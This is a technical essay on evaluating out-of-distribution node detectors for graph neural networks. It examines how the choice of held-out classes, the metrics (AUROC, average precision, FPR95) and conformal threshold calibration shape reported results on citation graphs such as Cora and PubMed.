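Leave-out-class tests on homophilic citation graphs favour detectors that make good use of links. Most links in these graphs join nodes of the same class, so few connect ID nodes to OOD nodes, whichever classes are withheld. The tests therefore rarely include the conditions under which averaging over neighbours fails. A detector could rank well on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed mainly because it assumes that neighbours are either both ID or both OOD.

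An extra averaging step often improves detection only modestly, because an ordinary GNN has already averaged features. On Cora, Bao and colleagues report 91.36% for MSP and 92.75% for GNNSafe++, although GNNSafe++ also trained on example OOD nodes. Hoffmann and colleagues withheld each class in turn on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed and averaged the results. With three standard GNNs, their rule improved on the best other detector by 1 to 5 points. GPN gains more on some graphs because its gain is measured from evidence computed without links.

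One defence of these benchmarks is that real new classes often cluster too. Papers in a new field cite each other, and new kinds of fraud may involve the same accounts. *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* criticises tests that choose OOD nodes at random, because a new OOD node may pass its property on to its neighbours, as in an epidemic. If so, clustered OOD nodes make a test more realistic than scattered ones, and a detector should exploit the clustering.

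Hoffmann and colleagues tested averaging on classes that really appeared over time. For each year, they trained on papers up to that year and tested on the next year's graph. On the arXiv citation graph, where 21 subject areas appeared during the test period, averaging beat the best other detector by 4 to 7 points with three of four models and trailed it by 1 point with the fourth. On two graphs from the computer-science bibliography dblp, where the classes are conferences, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 1. They conclude that averaging never reduces performance, but their own results include several losses.

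Both dblp graphs are much less homophilic than arXiv by a measure that adjusts for the number of classes. Papers at a new conference may cover familiar topics and cite papers from established conferences, so they need not form a separate cluster. The reply therefore holds better for new subjects than for new venues.

Averaging helps detect papers from a new field only once the field has grown enough for its papers to cite each other. The first paper has no others from the field to cite. In the worked example, averaging gives an OOD node with 10 ID neighbours a mean score of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for an ID node whose neighbours are all ID. AUROC for such nodes is 75%, slightly below the 76% without averaging. A leave-out-class test, however, usually withholds a whole established field at once.

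## How the choice of held-out classes changes the result

An experimenter who withholds whole classes has to choose which ones, and even a small graph offers many choices. With seven classes, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to decide which to withhold. One of these withholds nothing, and eight leave fewer than two classes for the classifier to tell apart, so 119 are usable. If exactly three classes are withheld, as in Stadler and colleagues' test on CoraML, there are 35 possible choices.

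Stadler and colleagues reported one of those 35, with classes 4 to 6 withheld, and Meneghini and colleagues still withheld the same classes in 2026. On the related Cora graph, *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) withheld rule learning and case-based methods in one test and those two plus probabilistic methods in another, while Hoffmann and colleagues withheld each class in turn.

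### Five selections per graph

The table lists the last, first and random classes that Yu and colleagues withheld from each graph. The second column gives the number of possible selections of the same size.

| Graph | Possible | Last | First | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 35 | 4–6 | 0–2 | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 5} |
| CiteSeer | 15 | 4, 5 | 0, 1 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {0, 5} |
| PubMed | 3 | 2 | 0 | {1} |
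| Amazon Photo | 56 | 5–7 | 0–2 | {3, 4, 5}, {1, 4, 6}, {2, 3, 7} |
| Amazon Computers | 252 | 5–9 | 0–4 | {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 5, 8, 9} |
| Coauthor CS | 1,365 | 11–14 | 0–3 | {1, 2, 9, 12}, {3, 6, 10, 13}, {2, 3, 6, 10} |
| Coauthor Physics | 10 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | {2, 3}, {0, 4}, {1, 2} |
| OGBN-Arxiv | about 40 billion | 25–39 | 0–14 | three sets of 15 |

The next table gives AUROC in percent for the last classes, the first classes and the first random set.

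| Graph | Detector | Last | First | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | Energy | 86.14 | 84.45 | 86.45 |
| CoraML | GNNSafe | 89.04 | 87.36 | 86.18 |
| CiteSeer | Ensemble | 82.68 | 90.16 | 81.54 |
| CiteSeer | GPN | 85.96 | 88.95 | 69.78 |
| PubMed | Energy | 66.47 | 64.02 | 49.78 |
| PubMed | GNNSafe | 67.28 | 67.94 | 48.53 |
| PubMed | GNN trained towards GKDE | 68.69 | 60.55 | 61.74 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | Energy | 67.42 | 76.00 | 79.51 |
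| OGBN-Arxiv | GNNSafe | 69.23 | 80.07 | 68.53 |

The energy score's detection performance varies by only 2 points on CoraML depending on which classes are held out, but by 12 points on OGBN-Arxiv and 17 on PubMed. On PubMed, it falls to chance when class 1 is held out. The GNN trained towards GKDE still reaches 61.74% on that class, so a class that is hard for one detector may be easier for another.

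The ranking of the detectors also changes. On CiteSeer, GPN beats the ensemble by 3 points on the last classes but trails it by 12 on the random set. The second and third CiteSeer selections both include class 1, so replacing class 0 with class 2 was enough to lower GPN's AUROC by 19 points. Some of that drop may come from unstable training, because GPN's results on the random set have a standard deviation of 11 points.

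GNNSafe differs from the plain energy score by averaging over neighbours, and the effect of this averaging also depends on which classes are held out. On OGBN-Arxiv, averaging improves detection by 2 points when the last classes are held out and by 4 when the first are, but worsens it by 11 for the random set. Differences in how often papers in the held-out classes cite papers in the retained classes would explain this, but Yu and colleagues do not report those citation rates.

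Settings tuned on one selection of held-out classes may not suit another. Yu and colleagues tuned the two training penalties of their detector with the last classes held out, then kept those settings for the other selections. On CoraML, the penalties raised AUROC from 88.06% to 89.97% when the last classes were held out, but lowered it from 87.00% to 85.91% when the first were. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

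### Two divisions in GLIP-OOD

In *GLIP-OOD*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on four graphs, dividing each graph's classes into retained and held-out classes in two ways. The graphs were Cora, CiteSeer, WikiCS (Wikipedia articles on computer science) and Ele-Computers (electronic products). They trained a two-layer GNN on 20 labeled nodes per retained class and tested it on 500 ID and 500 OOD nodes. Each cell gives the value for the first division, then the second.

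| Graph | Retained classes | MSP | GNNSafe | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0–2 / 2–4 | 78.31 / 79.82 | 87.18 / 88.19 | 84.60 / 88.91 |
| CiteSeer | 0–2 / 2–4 | 73.16 / 75.83 | 78.36 / 80.29 | 74.57 / 76.12 |
| Ele-Computers | 0–2 / 2–5 | 65.18 / 73.05 | 74.38 / 83.42 | 68.68 / 80.87 |
| WikiCS | 0–3 / 2–5 | 78.84 / 77.37 | 89.25 / 86.46 | 89.58 / 86.96 |

On Cora, GNNSafe leads GRASP by 2.6 points in the first division and trails it by 0.7 in the second. With only five runs, the second gap is too small to show which detector is better, but GNNSafe no longer has a clear lead. The largest changes are on Ele-Computers, where all three detectors gain between 8 and 12 points. The second division of that dataset also keeps four classes instead of three, so the gain could come from the extra class, the different classes or both.

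The team's own detector ranked first on all four graphs in both class splits when it was given the names of the held-out classes. It is a pretrained model that compares nodes with class names, so its lead is weak evidence of how detectors without those names would perform.

*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a third division of Cora, which retains classes 2, 4, 5 and 6. With this division, MSP scores 84.14%, 6 points more than in the first division. GNNSafe and GRASP score nearly the same, at 90.73% and 91.11%.

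### Near and far classes

A withheld class is near if it resembles a retained class and far if it resembles none. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* withholds machine learning and human-computer interaction from CiteSeer and retains artificial intelligence. A machine-learning paper probably shares much of its vocabulary with papers on artificial intelligence, and a paper on human-computer interaction probably shares less.

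PubMed has no far classes in this sense, because all its articles concern diabetes. Its three classes are experimental studies, type 1 and type 2. This may explain why most detectors do worse on PubMed than on CoraML, whichever class is held out.

In *Towards OOD Detection in Graph Classification from Uncertainty Estimation Perspective*, a study of whole-graph detection, Bazhenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) withheld each class in turn on five datasets. One dataset contains 11,929 discussion threads from 11 Reddit forums. The forums whose representations lay farthest from the others, such as TrollXChromosomes, tended to be the easiest to detect when withheld.

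How hard a withheld class is to detect depends on the score as well as on the class's distance from the others, as another of their datasets illustrates. Its ten classes are graphs with 1 to 10 triangles. Scores based on the entropy of the predicted probabilities did worse when the withheld class was at an end of the range than when it was in the middle. A classifier trained without five-triangle graphs may split its probability between four and six, which raises the entropy. One trained without ten-triangle graphs has only nine as a close alternative and can assign it a high probability. Yet the internal representations of graphs with one triangle were easier to separate from the rest than those of graphs with five, which suggests that the end classes are easier to detect with a score based on distance.

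Bazhenov and colleagues also found that a model may assign unfamiliar graphs to the same familiar class. One of their models often assigned threads from the withheld Reddit forum to WorldNews, whichever forum they withheld. They call WorldNews a default ID class. When WorldNews is withheld, the model has to assign its threads to other classes, so the test changes even though the number of classes stays the same. AUROC ignores the predicted class, so it cannot show this pattern. A table of withheld classes against predicted classes would show it without extra training. Node classifiers could also have default classes, but this study doesn't test them.

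### Class size and irrelevant features

Large withheld classes contribute more pairs to AUROC, so a large class similar to the retained ones can lower the result even if the detector identifies several small, dissimilar classes well. The size of the retained classes also affects training. Stadler and colleagues sample labels proportionally, which gives large classes more labeled examples. Yu and colleagues use 20 labels per class on most graphs, so there a large class with many subtopics gets no more examples than a small, uniform one.

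A class may also differ from the others in some property unrelated to its meaning. In the AIDS dataset, another whole-graph example, the classes are molecules active and inactive against HIV. *On Using Classification Datasets to Evaluate Graph Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2020) reports that the active molecules have 37.6 nodes on average and the inactive ones 10.2. A detector could separate many of them by counting atoms, without learning anything about HIV. In a citation graph, abstract length or the number of references could have the same effect if it differed between fields.

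### The objection to arbitrary classes

In their study of synthetic OOD examples, Xu and colleagues criticize most node-level tests for treating randomly selected classes as OOD. They argue that this choice can undermine the usual assumption that a classifier is less confident on OOD nodes. If the retained classes closely resemble the withheld ones, the classifier may not learn a boundary that separates them. Broad and varied retained classes may also cover so many features that a withheld node fits one of them well.

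Many papers hold out the first or last classes in a dataset's numbering rather than choosing classes at random. The numbering is usually unrelated to which classes are likely to be new, so the objection to random selection applies to these papers too.

On PubMed with two retained classes, the classifier labels about 89% of ID articles correctly, but its confidence, measured by the energy score, detects the withheld class with an AUROC of only 58.61%. GNNSafe++, which trains on labeled examples of OOD nodes, reaches 88.52%. The withheld articles therefore differ from the others in ways that a GNN can learn, but training it on only the two retained classes does little to make it learn them.

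Xu and colleagues conclude that detectors should train on real or synthetic OOD examples. This can improve detection, but it leaves the choice of withheld classes just as arbitrary, which was their own objection to the test. A hard selection can still be appropriate. New research fields often grow out of existing ones, so a library may well need to detect near classes. The more serious problem is that a paper with one arbitrary selection gives no reason to think that the selection is as difficult as the intended use.

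### Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar classes

Zhao and Akoglu found an extreme effect of class choice in early work on whole-graph outlier detection. They took datasets with two classes, kept all the graphs of one class as inliers and added a random 10% of the other class as outliers, then swapped the roles. The detectors flagged graphs that differed from the rest, without using class labels.

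On DD, a dataset of protein structures, one detector had an AUROC of 81.5% when the outliers were non-enzymes and 18.6% when they were enzymes. A second detector got 82.4% and 19.4%. Each detector's two results add up to about 100%, as expected when a detector ranks one class above the other regardless of which is the outlier. If a random non-enzyme has probability P of scoring higher than a random enzyme, AUROC is P when non-enzymes are the outliers and 1 − P when enzymes are. The results stayed almost the same when the share of the outlier class that was sampled varied from 5% to 85%.

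Zhao and Akoglu attribute the reversal to two conditions that must occur together. One class is more spread out than the other in the detector's representation, and the two classes overlap. The first detector compares graphs by counting the neighbourhood patterns they share, then gives high scores to graphs in sparse regions. Larger neighbourhoods produce more distinct patterns, so graphs share fewer of them and move apart. This happens faster in a varied class, such as "non-enzymes", than in a uniform one.

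Swapping which class is held out can move AUROC from well above chance to well below it. Suppose two classes are normally distributed along a line, both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a detector scores each point by its distance from 0. If the wider class is held out, AUROC is 80%. If the narrower class is held out, AUROC is 20%, because its points tend to lie closer to 0 than those of the training class. This reversal requires the classes to overlap as well as differ in spread. If they didn't overlap, a detector fitted to either one could recognise the other.

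The results support this account, although parts of the paper's text describe enzymes as the more spread-out class on DD, which the AUROC figures contradict. Across ten datasets and 11 detectors, the two versions differed by at least 20 points in 67.3% of cases when one class was defined only as "not X", and in 30.6% when both were specific categories. On a dataset of actor networks from action and romance films, the first detector did better than chance in both versions, scoring 60.3% and 65.1%.

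Leave-out-class tests on nodes don't necessarily reverse in this way, because a node classifier trains on the labels of the retained classes, and swapping the classes means training a new classifier with different representations. The breadth of the retained classes can still matter, especially for scores based on density or distance. A test that withholds a narrow field and retains broad ones resembles the harder version of Zhao and Akoglu's experiment.

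### Fixed partitions or many partitions

A fixed partition lets researchers compare methods on the same task, so no method benefits from an easier selection of withheld classes. Meneghini and colleagues also have a practical reason to keep the partition fixed. One of their methods combines predictions from GNNs trained on resampled versions of the graph, which is straightforward only if all the GNNs use the same classes.

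However, the comparison is fair only for that partition, since GPN and the ensemble swap order on CiteSeer when the partition changes. Reusing the same partition also encourages researchers to keep designs that happen to suit it. Reporting class names would help, because class numbers may refer to different fields in different versions of a graph. *GLIP-OOD*, for example, uses yet another version of CiteSeer, with 3,186 papers.

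Testing all 35 three-class selections on CoraML with Stadler and colleagues' 100 runs each would take 3,500 runs per method. But most of the benefit is available without extra runs. Suppose a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 5 points between partitions and 2 points between runs on the same partition. With P randomly chosen partitions and R runs on each, the standard error of the average is

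√(5² / P + 2² / (P · R))

Running one partition 100 times gives a standard error of 5.0 points, nearly all of it from the choice of classes. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 partitions, with five runs each, reduces the standard error to 1.1 points. The formula assumes that there are many more possible partitions than tested ones, as on Coauthor CS. PubMed has only three possible partitions, so an experimenter can test them all.

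Testing on several partitions would also show the spread of results, the worst case and how often one detector beats another, which an average alone can hide. The first detector's two results on DD average 50%, the same as random scores, although it separates the classes well in one version and ranks them backwards in the other. Zhao and Akoglu question such averages for this reason. An average over all partitions also gives every selection equal weight, but a user may expect new classes of a particular kind.

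Withholding one class at a time requires less computation, with seven rounds of training on Cora and 40 on OGBN-Arxiv, and gives a separate AUROC for each class. But it doesn't measure what happens when several related classes are missing together. If an experimenter withholds only machine learning from CiteSeer, the classifier still trains on artificial intelligence, so the test never covers the case in which both fields are new.

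## Accuracy, ranking and rejection: what each metric shows

AUROC is the share of OOD–ID pairs that a detector ranks correctly. It doesn't measure whether the classifier predicts the right classes, so researchers also report ID accuracy. For example, shifting the labels on a classifier's outputs by one place, so that the output trained on theory papers now stands for rule learning, makes almost every prediction wrong. But AUROC stays the same if the detector uses MSP, entropy or energy, because these scores depend on the logits' values and not on which class each logit belongs to.

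High accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection either. In *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023) prove that GPN can reach the lowest possible training loss and perfect accuracy while giving OOD nodes unlimited evidence. In their construction, the OOD nodes have the same kind of features as one retained class and link only to that class and to each other. GPN's encoder may also discard features that would help detection. In the paper's example, the term "actor-critic" would identify unfamiliar papers on reinforcement learning, but the encoder may discard it because it doesn't help separate papers on support vector machines from papers on neural networks.

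### Fewer classes, higher accuracy

In a leave-out-class test, ID accuracy covers only the retained classes, so it isn't comparable with accuracy on all classes. Suppose a classifier for seven fields is tested on 100 papers from the retained fields. It labels 80 correctly, assigns 8 to fields that the test will withhold, and assigns 12 to the wrong retained field. When the withheld fields are removed as options, those 8 papers need new labels. If 6 of the new labels are correct, accuracy rises to 86%, although the classifier has learned nothing new about those papers.

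The set of test papers also changes, because papers from the withheld fields are excluded. Both changes contribute to the gap of almost 8 points between GPN's two accuracies on CoraML's validation papers.

ID accuracy also excludes the labels given to OOD papers. About 45% of CoraML's test papers come from withheld fields, so any label they receive is wrong. GPN's accuracy on the remaining papers is 88.51%, but if nobody removed the OOD papers, GPN would label only about 49% of all test papers correctly.

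### Giving up accuracy for detection

In Stadler and colleagues' benchmark on OGBN-Arxiv, GPN's AUROC is 4.1 points higher than that of the ensemble of GNNs, but its ID accuracy is 2.3 points lower (73.84% against 76.12%). GPN mislabels about 23 more of every 1,000 ID papers, but correctly orders about 40 more of every 1,000 pairs of one OOD and one ID paper. A library that files papers automatically might prefer the ensemble, while one looking for new fields might prefer GPN.

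Scores computed from a trained classifier avoid this trade-off because they don't change its predictions. Detectors that replace the classifier's output layer can change both accuracy and AUROC. On the arXiv graph, Hoffmann and colleagues report 66% accuracy and 52% AUROC for one model with a score based on its softmax probabilities. When they replaced the softmax layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, accuracy fell to 52% and AUROC rose to 60%.

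An October 2026 rerun on CoraML by Meneghini and colleagues contains a more extreme pair. The rerun includes two versions of Zhao and colleagues' detector: S-BGCN-K, which trains towards the distance-based GKDE estimate, and S-BGCN-T-K, which also learns from a second network, called a teacher. The table gives AUROC for total uncertainty, the entropy of a node's average class probabilities.

| Detector | ID accuracy | AUROC, withheld classes |
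|---|---|---|
| S-BGCN-K | 51.3% | 86.5% |
| GPN | 80.2% | 83.6% |
| S-BGCN-T-K | 78.6% | 88.5% |

On AUROC alone, S-BGCN-K beats GPN by 3 points, but it mislabels almost half of the papers. The teacher version recovers most of the accuracy and also detects out-of-distribution nodes better, so S-BGCN-K's AUROC did not require such low accuracy.

These accuracies may not come from the same trained classifiers as the AUROCs. GPN's 80.2% is much closer to its earlier accuracy with all seven fields (81.57%) than to its accuracy with three withheld (88.51%). If the rerun measured accuracy on all seven fields, each row combines results from two training runs of the same design. S-BGCN-K could then have been more accurate in the leave-out-class test.

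A gap between two published pairs of accuracy and AUROC figures can also come from tuning. Hart and colleagues add a penalty to GPN's training that keeps the representations or evidence of linked papers similar. On CoraML, their version raises accuracy from 88.51% to 90.06% and AUROC from 86.28% to 87.20%. On CiteSeer, it raises AUROC from 70.74% to 78.98%, but only 1 point of that gain comes from the penalty. Retuning an existing training weight added 3 points, and also letting the activation function vary added another 4.

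### Adjusting the weight of outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which trains a detector on examples of OOD nodes, makes the exchange between accuracy and detection explicit. The total loss is

total loss = classification loss + λ · exposure loss

The exposure loss is high when example OOD nodes get scores typical of ID nodes, or ID nodes get scores typical of OOD nodes. λ sets the weight of this loss relative to the classification loss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (2025), which concerns graphs with several types of nodes and links, uses a weight α to balance the two losses.

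Suppose a model has a single adjustable weight θ, a classification loss of θ² and an exposure loss of (θ − 1)². The total loss, θ² + λ(θ − 1)², is lowest at θ = λ / (1 + λ), so increasing λ reduces the exposure loss but raises the classification loss. With λ = 0.05, θ is about 0.05, the classification loss is almost 0 and the exposure loss is 0.91. With λ = 1, θ is 0.5 and both losses are 0.25. With λ = 9, θ is 0.9, the classification loss is 0.81 and the exposure loss is 0.01.

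A real network has thousands of weights, so it can often reduce both losses at once. The two losses conflict when an OOD paper and an ID paper have similar representations, because making the OOD paper look unfamiliar also weakens the evidence for the ID paper's class.

The next table compares detectors trained without OOD examples to related detectors trained with them. The PubMed results and the first Cora row come from Xu and colleagues, who withheld classes. The last three rows come from *What Information Matters?* (2026), where altered links define the OOD nodes. OE is standard outlier exposure. All figures are percentages.

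| Test | Detectors | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, withheld class | MSP → OE | 87.8 → 85.1 | 65.9 → 82.4 |
| PubMed, withheld class | GNNSafe → GNNSafe++ | 89.2 → 87.6 | 59.5 → 88.5 |
| Cora, withheld classes | MSP → OE | 87.5 → 88.2 | 84.1 → 93.6 |
| Cora, altered links | MSP → OE | 75.5 → 71.8 | 70.9 → 68.0 |
| Cora, altered links | GNNSafe → GNNSafe++ | 77.5 → 77.7 | 87.6 → 90.2 |
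| Cora, altered links | NODESAFE → NODESAFE++ | 79.0 → 67.7 | 92.3 → 89.6 |

Only the PubMed results show the expected trade-off. On Cora, exposure sometimes improved both figures and sometimes worsened both. The accuracy of NODESAFE++ also had a standard deviation of almost 13 points across runs, so a few failed runs may account for much of its drop.

MSP and GNNSafe both score an ordinary trained classifier, yet their accuracies on PubMed differ by 1.4 points. This is probably because Xu and colleagues stop training when the sum of AUROC and ID accuracy no longer improves, so the choice of score affects when training ends. A loss of 1 or 2 points after exposure could partly have the same cause.

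Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy in ways that ordinary ID accuracy doesn't show. Li and colleagues trained two image classifiers on the same ten classes, one with outlier exposure and one without. The exposed classifier was over 10% less accurate on pictures from those classes when their appearance had changed. A similar test on graphs would measure accuracy on nodes from familiar classes after the nodes' features or links have changed.

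The sum of accuracy and AUROC that Xu and colleagues use for stopping can hide differences between models. On PubMed, GNNSafe++ has an accuracy of 87.60% and an AUROC of 88.52%, which add up to 176.12. A version of Xu and colleagues' own method has 86.36% and 89.85%, which add up to 176.21. The sums are nearly equal, but GNNSafe++ labels more of the familiar articles correctly, while the version of Xu and colleagues' method ranks unfamiliar ones better. Adding the figures assumes that a point of accuracy is worth a point of AUROC. Reporting both figures for several values of λ would let users choose their own trade-off.

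### Finding new classes and finding mistakes

Misclassification detection tests whether a score is higher for nodes the classifier labels wrongly than for nodes it labels correctly. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of its ID papers, and two detectors score the same test nodes.

Detector A gives these mistakes the highest scores, OOD papers the next highest and correctly labeled ID papers the lowest. Its AUROC is 100% for mistakes and 90% for OOD papers, because each OOD paper outscores only the 90% of ID papers that are labeled correctly. Detector B scores all OOD papers above all ID papers but orders the ID papers at random, so its AUROC is 100% for OOD papers and 50% for mistakes.

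An OOD test therefore ranks B first. But a user who wants to remove every wrong label should choose A, because it puts all the wrong labels, including any label on an OOD paper, above all the correct ones.

Hart and colleagues tested how well their model's uncertainty scores detect a withheld class and, using the full set of classes, how well they detect the model's mistakes. On PubMed, the epistemic score detected the withheld class better, with an AUROC of 81.8% against 75.2% for the aleatoric score. The aleatoric score detected mistakes better, at 80.1% against 72.9%. The epistemic score differed slightly between the tests. It used total evidence to detect the withheld class and evidence for the leading class to detect mistakes.

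A change that improves detection of withheld classes can worsen detection of mistakes. On CoraML, Hart and colleagues' version of GPN raised AUROC for withheld classes by 0.9 points but lowered AUROC for mistakes from 81.2% to 75.8%. One possible reason is that the new penalty makes linked papers more alike, so a paper on the border between two fields may receive the same confident prediction as its neighbours.

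### How many flags are right

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks papers, but a user has to decide which ones to check. Suppose a detector flags 50% of OOD papers and 5% of ID papers in a collection of 10,000.

In a collection of 10,000 papers, a detector flags 50% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) papers and 5% of the in-distribution (ID) papers. If half of the papers are OOD, it flags 2,500 OOD papers and 250 ID papers, so 91% of its 2,750 flags are correct. If only 1% are OOD, it flags 50 OOD papers and 495 ID papers, so 9% of its 545 flags are correct. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases because only the prevalence, the share of papers that are OOD, has changed.

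| OOD share | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |

Many leave-out-class tests have a high OOD share, such as 50% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 45% on CoraML. A new field in a real library might start with far fewer papers, so the share of flags that are correct in a balanced test is a poor guide to how much checking the library would have to do.

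### Average precision

Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on the threshold. Average precision summarises it over all possible thresholds. Cai and colleagues define it as

AP = Σ_j (R_j − R_{j−1}) · P_j

where P_j and R_j are precision and recall after flagging every node down to the j-th highest distinct score, and R₀ is 0. Only steps that add OOD nodes count, since recall doesn't change otherwise.

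The earlier AUROC example had two OOD papers with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three ID papers with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flagging only the top paper gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. The second OOD paper ranks third, so precision is 2/3 when recall reaches 1. Average precision is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 83%, which happens to equal the AUROC.

Replacing each ID paper with ten identical copies leaves AUROC at 83% but moves the second OOD paper down to twelfth place, where precision is 2/12. Average precision falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/12 = 58%. Cai and colleagues therefore report average precision separately for each OOD share.

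Many papers report this figure as AUPR. Connecting the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines instead of steps, as some programs do, would give 79% for the original five papers. The choice matters most in small tests.

Average precision also depends on which group counts as positive. For detecting mistakes on CoraML, Hart and colleagues report an AUPR of 89.95% for their version and 49.51% for GPN, although their version has the lower AUROC (75.8%). They suggest their version may be better at putting real mistakes at the top of the ranking.

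The numbers don't fit that explanation. With an AUROC of 75.8%, AUPR is highest when 75.8% of the mistakes rank above all correct predictions and the rest rank below them. If 18% of the predictions are wrong, as with GPN on CoraML's validation papers, the highest possible AUPR is about 80%. An AUPR of 89.95% would require about 60% of the predictions to be wrong. More likely, the calculation for the new version counted correct predictions as positive. A random ranking would then score about 82%, so 89.95% would be unremarkable.

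### Two error rates called FPR95

FPR95 reports errors at a single threshold, but papers set this threshold in two ways.

- **Fixed by ID nodes:** the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes as familiar, and FPR95 is the share of OOD nodes that it also accepts. Cai and colleagues use this version.
- **Fixed by OOD nodes:** the threshold flags 95% of OOD nodes, and FPR95 is the share of ID nodes that it also flags. Xu and colleagues use this version.

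In both versions, lower is better and a random score gets 95%. Neither depends on the OOD share, because each measures an error rate within one group. The same detector can still get very different results on the two.

Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their means are 0 and 1.645. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID nodes and 50% of OOD nodes, as the detector in the earlier example does. FPR95 is 50% in the first version. In the second version, catching 95% of OOD nodes requires lowering the threshold to 0, which flags half of the ID nodes, so FPR95 is again 50%.

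If the standard deviation of the OOD scores doubles to 2, the first version stays at 50%. The second version rises to 95% because more OOD nodes now have low scores, and catching 95% of all OOD nodes requires a threshold of −1.645, which also flags 95% of ID nodes. AUROC falls from 88% to 77%.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. On WikiCS, Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.2% for GNNSafe and 79.8% for the plain energy score. But at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD articles, GNNSafe also flags 79.3% of the ID articles, compared with 73.2% for the energy score. GNNSafe orders more ID–OOD pairs correctly but gives some OOD articles very low scores. If a detector must catch nearly all OOD nodes, the energy score is the better of the two here.

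A user can set the first version's threshold with ID nodes alone, but setting the second version's threshold requires labeled OOD nodes, which are usually missing when a new class appears.

### Choosing a threshold without OOD nodes

A detector can rank nodes well and still classify them badly at a given threshold. On Cora, Hoffmann and colleagues' best detector has an AUROC of 98%, but its micro F1 score is only 0.143 at a fixed threshold of 0.1. With two groups, micro F1 is the share of nodes classified correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that this threshold put every node in the same group. They withheld each of Cora's seven classes in turn, so on average one node in seven (0.143) was OOD. The score matches that share, so the threshold must have flagged every node as OOD.

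On the arXiv graph, the same threshold again put all nodes in one group and scored 0.982. Papers from new classes are rare there, so accepting every paper is right for nearly all of them, even though it finds no new class.

Their alternative, Open-WRF, uses an estimate q of the OOD share. It labels the fraction q of nodes with the highest scores as OOD and the rest as ID, then trains a second classifier on these provisional labels. With q = 0.1, it scored 0.717 on Cora, much higher than 0.143 but lower than the 0.857 that flagging no nodes would have scored. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that the best fixed threshold can beat Open-WRF, although finding that threshold requires labeled OOD nodes.

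Another approach limits the share of ID nodes that the detector flags by mistake. The user sets aside some ID nodes that were not used as labeled training examples, computes their scores and places the threshold near the top of that range. Labeled training nodes are unsuitable because the model was fitted to them, so a threshold based on their scores would probably be too low and flag too many new ID nodes.

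Conformal calibration turns this into an exact rule. With n calibration nodes, the p-value of a new node is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the node's score) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the node if p is at most α, the error rate the user will accept. With 99 calibration nodes and α = 5%, it flags a node whose score is among the top five of the 100 scores.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that if the new node is ID, every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new node then has a 5% chance of being among the top five. This holds for any scoring rule, even a poor one, that treats the calibration nodes and the new node alike.

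Even when this condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over random choices of calibration nodes. Across sets of 99 nodes, the true error rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The rate can also differ between classes, for example 2% for neural networks and 15% for rule learning. The guarantee doesn't cover OOD nodes, so a random score would satisfy it while flagging only 5% of them.

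### Calibration when nodes are linked

Linked nodes affect each other's scores, so node scores are not independent, but they can still be exchangeable. Suppose a transductive model has finished training on a citation graph, and every unlabeled ID paper has a fixed score. If someone draws 100 of these papers at random and then picks one of them at random as the test paper, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. This is true even if links influenced every score, because the draw doesn't depend on the links.

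This matches the conditions that Cai and colleagues give for conformal prediction on graphs, which are a random split of the nodes in a transductive graph and a method whose results don't depend on node order. In practice, these conditions can fail for several reasons.

Using papers from 2020 for calibration and papers from 2021 for testing is not a random split, and vocabulary and citation habits may have changed between the two years. Labeled papers may also be better known and have more citations than unlabeled ones. In an inductive setting, a new paper adds links to the graph, which can change the scores of the calibration papers it cites.

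A detector can also treat calibration nodes and test nodes differently. GRASP links many of its known ID nodes to each other before averaging scores. If these included the calibration nodes, their scores would be more in-distribution than those of comparable test nodes, and the detector would flag more than 5% of new ID nodes. The calibration nodes therefore have to be left out of the linking step.

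Whole-graph detection avoids some of these problems because separate graphs don't link to each other. Cai and colleagues describe CGOD, a whole-graph detector that adjusts its scoring rule on one set of ID graphs and calibrates on another. They warn that updating a detector's reference examples during the test changes its scoring rule, so a guarantee has to account for these updates.

Even a valid 5% limit may allow too many false flags when OOD nodes are rare. In the normal-distribution example with equal spreads and an OOD share of 1%, only 9% of the flags are correct. Lowering α to 0.5% would raise this to about 26%, but would reduce the share of OOD papers detected from 50% to 18%. The stricter limit also requires at least 199 calibration papers, more than the 140 labeled papers that Kipf and Welling used to train their classifier on Cora.

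## What the detector may see before the test

Conformal calibration sets a threshold using only ID nodes, but the detector that produces the scores may already have used information about OOD nodes. Even when the labels of the withheld classes are hidden, the detector may have access to other information about those classes. Whether it is fair to use that information depends on whether a real user would have it.

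| Information about the OOD nodes | A real user has it when |
|---|---|
| Features and links, without labels | the graph already contains the nodes, as in an archive sorted once |
| Labeled examples for training | someone has confirmed earlier cases, such as past fraud |
| Names of the OOD classes | the user can list the new classes but has no examples of them |
| A pretrained model that knows the classes | the classes are older than the model's training data |
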